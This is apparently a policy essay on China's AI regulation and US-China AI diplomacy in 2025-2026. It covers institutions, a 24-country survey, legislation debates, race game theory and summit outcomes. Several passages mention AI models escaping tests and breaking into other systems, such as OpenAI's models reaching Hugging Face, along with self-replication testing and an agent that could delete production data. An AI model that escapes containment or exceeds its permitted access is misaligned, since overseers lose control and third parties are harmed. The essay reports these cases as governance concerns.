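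The association is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT. Singer and colleagues think this design spared the government from choosing one institution over the others and let China take part in talks on advanced AI without imposing requirements that might slow its own developers. They suspect that the government backed the association mostly to gain a place in those talks. One member, an industrial research centre under MIIT, had little previous connection with AI safety, and they suggest that it may have been included to represent development interests.

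The association did take on a domestic task in July 2025, when it convened the session at which Chinese companies updated their safety commitments. Five companies that had not signed the first version joined. In the new version, the companies promise to assess more carefully how people could abuse AI in "frontier fields", but the association has no power to punish a company that breaks its promise.

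Individual institutes still do the testing. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a risk framework in July 2025 and a second version a year later. The first version has "yellow lines", at which a developer should add protection, and "red lines", at which it may have to restrict further development or release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. Such work gives China the skills for a national testing body. But no institute has a legal right to examine a company's strongest model before release, so regulators still depend largely on what companies tell them.

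### How 24 countries compare

Other governments have similar gaps. The Beijing-based World Internet Conference published *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* in November 2026, and Zeng Yi was one of three people who led the report. The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 questions, such as whether a country requires companies to report AI incidents, and combined the answers into 22 indicators. They stopped collecting evidence on 31 August.

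| Arrangement | Share of the 24 countries where it was relatively stable |
|---|---|
| Writing and updating standards | about two-thirds |
| Monitoring signs of risk | about two-thirds |
| Emergency response and review afterwards | about 40% |
| Adversarial testing and safety audits | under 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | about a quarter |
| Limits on deployment and on what systems may do | about a fifth |

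Governments have evidently found it easier to write standards than to restrict a product. The need for incident reporting is growing, since media reports of AI incidents and hazards rose from about 2,700 in 2024 to 4,600 in 2025, and passed the 2025 total in the first eight months of 2026. Some of the increase probably reflects greater press interest in AI.

China is one of eight upper-middle-income countries in the study. The group had made progress on institutions and monitoring but needed clearer responsibility for harm and closer cooperation with other countries. That broadly matches China's rules, although the group also includes countries as different as Brazil and Thailand. The method may misjudge China in particular because it counts published rules however well officials enforce them, and it can miss incident reports that companies send to regulators in private.

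A World Internet Conference report also advises caution in developing systems that could lead to superintelligence until people can show that those systems are safe and controllable. This advice goes further than anything in China's binding rules. Employees of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei contributed to the report, though it does not represent their companies' positions.

### The provinces as regulators

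Local offices handle part of the registration work. According to the ChatGPT answer on Cowhig's blog, 435 applications had registered locally by the end of 2025 because they used models already on the national register. That averages 14 for each of the 31 province-level regions, but AI companies are concentrated in a few places. Officials in Beijing, Shanghai and Zhejiang have probably handled many cases, while those in some inland provinces have probably handled too few to learn to recognize misleading test reports.

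Places with strong AI companies have priorities other than safety regulation. Singer and Sheehan cite reports that Zhejiang's authorities screened investors before they could meet DeepSeek's managers and told headhunters to leave its staff alone. Some employees reportedly handed in their passports. These measures take considerable administrative capacity, which Zhejiang used to protect a valuable company and its secrets rather than to examine its models.

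The OpenClaw episode of early 2026 showed that local adoption of AI can outpace regulators' control. Local governments and technology companies had widely adopted the AI agent. In February, MIIT warned through its database of software flaws that outsiders could take over the agent, and in March the national computer emergency team warned that it could misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators then restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies, and an industry alliance issued its own safety advice. The central response was quick but came from several bodies at once. Local governments were poorly placed to lead it because many used OpenClaw themselves.

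AI Plus sets targets for adoption but none for testing or incident reports, so regulators who work for a provincial leader will find it awkward to delay a popular system. A ministry cannot simply overrule the province, because the two have equal rank. Common national tests would help the weaker provinces most, because their officials could rely on others' expertise.

### One law or many small rules

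The State Council put an AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. In September 2023, scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published a model text that would make providers assess risks before and during a system's use. But ChatGPT had convinced the leadership that China was behind, and the government put off a comprehensive law in favour of small changes to existing rules.

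Officials have recently shown more urgency. In March 2026 the justice minister, He Rong, promised to speed up research on AI legislation. On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, promised to speed up the legislation itself. According to Caixin, Wang described a "basic and comprehensive" law supported by laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI, along with safety standards and ethical rules for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

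Life-cycle standards could close the largest gap in the present system if they cover development as well as release, because regulators could then ask about a model while only its developers are using it. However, Wang's reported remarks contain no date and do not settle which agency would enforce the law. Because the economic planning agency made the announcement, the drafters will probably weigh the cost to industry heavily.

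Many Chinese scholars doubt that one big law is the best way to govern a fast-changing technology. Xue Lan is a leading advocate of "agile governance" (敏捷治理), in which regulators match different tools to different kinds of risk and revise them often. Wen describes the yearly frameworks as "small steps at a quick pace" (小步快跑), a pace that a legislature would have had trouble matching. The first version dealt mainly with faults in AI systems and their uses, the second added effects on jobs and ethics, and the third treats agents and robots separately.

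The record of 2026 supports this view when it comes to warnings. Regulators responded to OpenClaw within weeks, while the AI law has been in preparation for more than three years. Regulators can also reuse existing tools, as the CAC did when it adapted its register of recommendation algorithms for generative AI. But repeated revision has not given regulators the power to inspect an unreleased model, and another voluntary framework won't either.

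A short law could supply that power and leave the technical thresholds to standards that TC260 can change every year. In *Science*, Zhu and colleagues, including some from DeepSeek and Alibaba, described the current flexible system as friendly to innovation and openness, but also called for a single AI law to make the rules clearer and more consistent.

### Do confident leaders regulate more?

Whether such a law will be strict depends partly on why Chinese regulation tightens and loosens. Singer and Sheehan attribute these shifts to the leaders' confidence in Chinese technology and in the economy, based on four periods since 2017.

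| Period | Position in AI, as leaders saw it | Economy | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Light |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Level or ahead in some fields | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Strict |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Looser |
| Since early 2025 | Strong after DeepSeek-R1 | Weak demand at home | Unsettled when they wrote |

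The theory's best example is from 2023. In April, the CAC published draft rules that would have required developers to guarantee that all their training data and outputs were true and accurate, which no developer could do. Scholars objected publicly, companies including Baidu lobbied privately, and by July the CAC had softened the rules. The timing fits the theory, since China was then worried about both its economy and America's lead in AI.

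The theory fits the other periods less well. Growth was healthy from 2017 to 2020, yet regulation was light, which suggests that confidence in technology matters more than the economy. The government also introduced its most important AI rules to date, those on generative AI, during what Singer and Sheehan count as a period of relaxation. With only three completed periods, almost any pattern could be a coincidence.

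Since early 2025, Chinese models have been strong while the economy has been weak. In that time, regulators have brought in compulsory labels, amended the Cybersecurity Law, written rules for human-like chatbots and promised faster legislation. They would be expected to hold back if the economy were the deciding factor, so this again suggests that technological confidence is the stronger cause.

However, the government tightened the rules only on particular products, and it pressed everyone to use more AI at the same time. Nothing in 2025 or 2026 resembles the campaign of 2020 to 2022, when regulators fined Alibaba $2.8 billion and halted the share sale of its affiliate Ant Group. Concern about the economy may explain why the government went no further.

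New products and accidents explain the content of the rules better than confidence does. Regulators turned to agents in 2026 because people had started to use them, and they wrote about models escaping from tests after this had happened. The two explanations would lead to different predictions if an American company took a long lead again. Singer and Sheehan's theory would then predict looser rules in China, even though the models would be more dangerous.

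## Rivalry with the United States and the pressure to accelerate

If an American company took a long lead, Chinese leaders would hear the argument that China should loosen its rules and build advanced AI quickly, because it would be worse for a rival to have it first. A leader could accept this argument while believing every warning in the *Qiushi* essay on human survival.

The American journalist Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, describes a version he often hears at home. America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but it can't do so unless China does, and China won't. A Chinese official can swap the names of the countries and reason the same way from three premises:

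1. AI decides national power.
2. The United States will not stop developing it.
3. If China slows down alone, it loses power and becomes no safer.

### Does AI decide national power?

American officials acted on this belief when they restricted chip exports to China in 2022. Brookings' *If superintelligence isnt imminent the Trump administration may be right to loosen* cites chip historian Chris Miller, who says the National Security Council had concluded that advanced chips "would drive progress in artificial intelligence". Many experts then thought that progress depended mainly on more data, larger models and more computing time, so a country without enough chips would fall behind. Chinese leaders could reasonably infer from the controls that Washington considered AI decisive.

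The premise is most convincing for cyberwarfare. A country with a better model may find flaws in its rival's power grid before the rival can repair them, so a lead of a few months could matter. The premise is much weaker for economic power, because growth depends on how well ordinary companies use AI, and they can do a great deal with models slightly behind the best.

Leads in AI have also been short. Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones by 2026, despite the chip controls. Being first is worth less if the rival catches up within a year, unless AI starts improving itself so fast that the leader stays ahead for good. People who expect this have the strongest reason both to race and to fear the result.

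Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, doubts that the two countries are competing for the same thing. He imagines Xi answering an American request to slow down by telling Trump to deal with his own runaway AI. His distinction between the two races was fair a few years ago, but it fits less well now that Zhipu is spending billions of yuan on self-improving models.

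### Will the United States stop?

President Trump has given Chinese leaders good reason to think the United States won't slow AI development. On 26 September 2026, the day after Xi's state visit ended, he told reporters that the country "is not going to be putting on brakes". According to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report, he compared fears about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming. He said that people who wanted brakes were trying to stop American progress "because we're leading China by a lot".

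Other Americans disagree with him, including members of Congress and the heads of some of the largest technology companies, who have called for a slower pace. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that in early October Trump again refused to work with China on AI safety, but also announced a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six large American technology companies. The accord will not reassure Beijing much, because companies can abandon it. Still, a new president or a serious accident could change American policy, so the premise is more likely to hold for the next two years than for the next ten.

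Many Americans make the same assumption about China, that it would carry on if America slowed down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, the technology executive Graylin calls this "one of the biggest misunderstandings". He is right that people assert it more often than they test it, but he sounds too confident that it is wrong. Chinese officials rejected the American calls for a slower pace in September, and even the *Qiushi* essay contains no appeal for Chinese developers to slow down.

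Refusing a leading rival's request to slow down is different from refusing a limit that binds both countries. Neither leader proposed a specific mutual limit when they met in 2026, so each government can keep citing the other's speed as the reason for its own.

### Does slowing down alone make a country safer?

An example with invented numbers helps to test the third premise. Suppose each country has a 10 per cent chance of causing a worldwide catastrophe if it races and a 2 per cent chance if it is careful. If both race, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19 per cent. If China alone is careful, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98 × 0.9, or 11.8 per cent.

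Suppose also that China would lose 100 units in a catastrophe. If one country races while the other is careful, the racing country gains a lead, and the careful country loses as much as the racing country gains. China's expected loss then depends on how much the lead is worth.

| Who races | Chance of catastrophe | China's loss if the lead is worth 10 | China's loss if the lead is worth 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
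| Both | 19% | 19 | 19 |
| Only the United States | 11.8% | 21.8 | 16.8 |
| Only China | 11.8% | 1.8 | 6.8 |
| Neither | about 4% | about 4 | about 4 |

When the lead is worth 10, China does better by racing, no matter what the United States does. The same is true for the United States, so both race and each loses 19, although each could have lost only 4. When the lead is worth 5, China does better by being careful, even if the United States races.

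Slowing down unilaterally therefore does bring some safety, contrary to the premise, and in the example it removes more than a third of the danger. Whether this is worth the lost power depends on how leaders weigh the two. If they put the harm from a catastrophe at 200 instead of 100, China would do better by being careful even with a lead worth 10.

In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, the economics writer Smith (2026) wants to make China "properly scared" of AI. In the example, this works without a treaty if Chinese leaders come to fear accidents more. If they instead come to fear American AI more, they value the lead more and have a stronger reason to race.

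Caution also often slows development less than it does in the example. Regulators could test models during development and require companies to report accidents without delaying most projects by more than a few weeks. China would benefit from these measures even if it adopted them alone, since a model that escaped from a Chinese laboratory might well reach Chinese networks first. Human review of self-improving systems is harder to defend to a government in a race, because the delay it causes keeps growing.

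### Waste that the race does not excuse

Even someone who accepts all three premises has little reason to defend most of the waste in China's AI drive. The race is to build the most advanced models, which developers train on large, well-connected clusters of good chips. A half-empty computing centre with a thousand cards that few developers want contributes almost nothing to that race. The money spent on it would do more for China's position if it went to a laboratory that can't afford to train its next model.

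Even idle centres give Chinese chipmakers some support by buying their products, since a young industry needs sales. But chipmakers also need customers who run demanding software on their chips and report what goes wrong, and they learn little from chips that nobody uses.

Rivalry does not justify leaving workers unprotected either. Paying unemployment benefits to delivery riders would not slow model training, and it might make rapid automation easier to sustain politically. Xi objected to welfarism before the competition over AI became so intense. Still, provinces can present almost any AI project as a contribution to national strength, which makes it awkward for planners in Beijing to refuse.

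### Chip controls push China in two directions

The United States restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines used to make them, which limits how fast Chinese developers can go, whatever the leadership wants. Chinese factories can't yet make up the shortfall, so laboratories have to ration computing time, rent it abroad or design models that need less of it.

US export controls also strengthen the case for spending more. An official who argues for fewer subsidies has to explain how China would cope if the United States cut off another product. The security minister and the NDRC both favour home-grown technology. Self-reliance in chips is therefore nearly the same policy as acceleration.

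The Brookings article argues that if superintelligence isn't close, the Trump administration may be right to loosen the controls, since stopping China from reaching it first is then a less urgent reason to withhold chips. But the United States has not loosened them steadily. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) describes new American curbs on AI chips around the time of the November meeting in Shenzhen. Chinese planners who see the rules change this often will want domestic suppliers even while they can buy American chips.

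U.S. export controls on chips also complicate any agreement to slow down AI development. If both countries froze the size of their training runs, the one with more and better chips would keep its advantage. China would probably ask for chips before agreeing, and the United States would fear that China would use them to speed up its own AI development.

### What each government recorded in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at two meetings in the autumn. Before their talks in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards and human control at the White House. The two leaders clearly differed in tone, but Xi did not publicly propose a limit on either country's models, so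 Trump's claim was closer to the truth than it first appears.

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue. Both then announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Washington, 23–25 September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue", meeting next by November; a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue", meeting next in November; a channel for incidents |
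| Shenzhen, 19 November | "Joint guardrails"; people involved in military decisions that use AI | Closer communication on AI safety risks; AI always under human control |

The accounts of the September meeting agree on almost everything except what to call AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts and explains that Trump had just renamed the technology "super intelligence" because he disliked the word "artificial". China's foreign ministry said it respected the change, but Chinese officials kept their own term. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists AI seventh of eight items. Trump said he and Xi "didn't spend that much time talking about" AI.

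The incident channel could still be useful. If an American model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Chinese officials might take this for a deliberate attack and retaliate. A quick explanation from Washington could prevent that if the two sides had agreed on what counts as an incident and who answers the call, and if Chinese officials believed the explanation. The channel would not make the escape less likely. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts valued the working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

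Accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more. At the meeting, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day he told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

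Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) contains one sentence on AI, in which Xi says that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The article attributes no remark on AI to Trump and doesn't mention guardrails, military decisions, or the AI Dialogue, which was due to meet that month.

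Chinese summaries of such meetings are usually short and leave out a lot, so the omission does not show that Trump and Bessent invented the agreement. But it lets China deny any specific promise. Trump's position is also unclear. Rejecting global rules is consistent with accepting a bilateral agreement, but in September he had also rejected cooperation with China, saying, "I would rather not integrate."

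The military understanding extends an earlier one, noted in MIRI's memo, in which Xi and President Joe Biden agreed in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Bessent's version covers all military decisions that use AI, which is far broader and much harder to define. A person could be "involved" by checking every target, or by approving a list of a thousand targets in one minute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

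### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China has put more public effort into a forum it helped create. Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation body in July 2025, and the World AI Cooperation Organization began work in Shanghai a year later. In *Qiushi*, Qing Yuan presents the organization as China's answer to calls from developing countries, which mostly lack the data centres and local-language data to build their own large models.

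Qing Yuan's essay also sets out fairly fully what Beijing wants from global governance. The United Nations should have the central role, with the new organisation alongside it. Richer countries should give poorer ones computing power, training and simple applications. Governments should make their technical standards and rules compatible, but each should choose its own way of regulating AI. The essay also objects to unilateral export controls.

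The new organisation could help countries respond to flaws in widely used open-source models. Qing Yuan writes that such flaws harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that conflicting disclosure rules delayed the response. Members could agree on a common form and a deadline for reporting these flaws. This would require little of them, and it would help even countries that have no AI industry.

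The organisation is poorly suited to controlling the most advanced models. The United States is not a founding member, so the organisation can't make rules for most of the leading laboratories. The principle that each government chooses its own regulation also makes inspections hard to justify, and without them a binding limit has little force because each country decides for itself whether it has complied. China has also added another body to a field that Qing Yuan already considers too crowded.

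Roytburg reports that China also uses open-source AI to court other countries. A government whose hospitals and schools run on Chinese models has a practical reason to favour Chinese standards. These models benefit countries that could not afford American services, but no international body could recall a dangerous model.

### Two readings of China's offers

MIRI interprets Chinese statements since at least 2017 as consistently signalling that Beijing is willing to coordinate on AI. Besides Xi's speeches, its memo quotes China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, who told the Security Council in 2023 that humanity must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". The 2017 date supports MIRI's interpretation, because a wish to escape the 2022 chip controls can't explain a statement made five years earlier. However, MIRI's source for 2017 is China's national AI plan, which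 also set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030.

A more sceptical reading is that the offers are meant to win influence and relief from export controls, and their content supports this. Qing Yuan would start with less sensitive projects, which would not weaken China's position in the race. If the United States accepted the demand that countries stop stretching the idea of national security, it would lose its official reason for the controls. None of the proposals includes a limit that a Chinese laboratory would have to obey.

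Both motives are probably present, since a government that fears losing control of AI would still want influence over the rules and access to better chips. An opinion article in The Straits Times argues that if Beijing wants to lead in AI, it must be willing to work with other nations on the threats they can agree on. It is impossible to tell from speeches how much each motive matters, because a government that wanted only influence would give the same speeches.

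### Commitments that others could check

A promise would be better evidence if it required China to give something up and foreigners could tell whether China had kept it. China could easily start by promising to report, through the new channel and within a day, any accident in which a Chinese model broke out of a test and reached foreign systems. American companies would detect some of these break-ins themselves, so they could compare what they found with what China reported. A government interested mainly in prestige would be reluctant to admit that its best models had misbehaved.

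Chinese and American institutes would learn more by testing each other's strongest models before release for an agreed list of dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers. Testers would not need the models' weights, but the tests would still reveal some of each side's capabilities to the other. A company could also hide its best model, so the tests would have to cover models used only internally.

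A limit on large training runs would be the hardest promise to keep and the most informative. Large clusters are difficult to conceal because they use so much power. If each chip and its cooling need 1 kilowatt, 100,000 chips need 100 megawatts, about as much as a small city, so satellites and electricity records would help inspectors find the building. But inspectors couldn't tell from outside whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions. They would need access to the operator's records, and probably to devices that log how the chips are used.

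A Chinese request for better chips fits either motive, but China's response to conditions on their sale would help distinguish the two. The United States could offer to sell advanced chips on the condition that they stay in registered data centres open to inspection. A government that mainly wanted safety and growth would have good reason to accept, though it might still fear spying. If China refused even with strong protection for its secrets, that would strengthen the case for the sceptical reading.

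Such a test would be fair only if the United States accepted similar inspections. Trump said of this in September, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."
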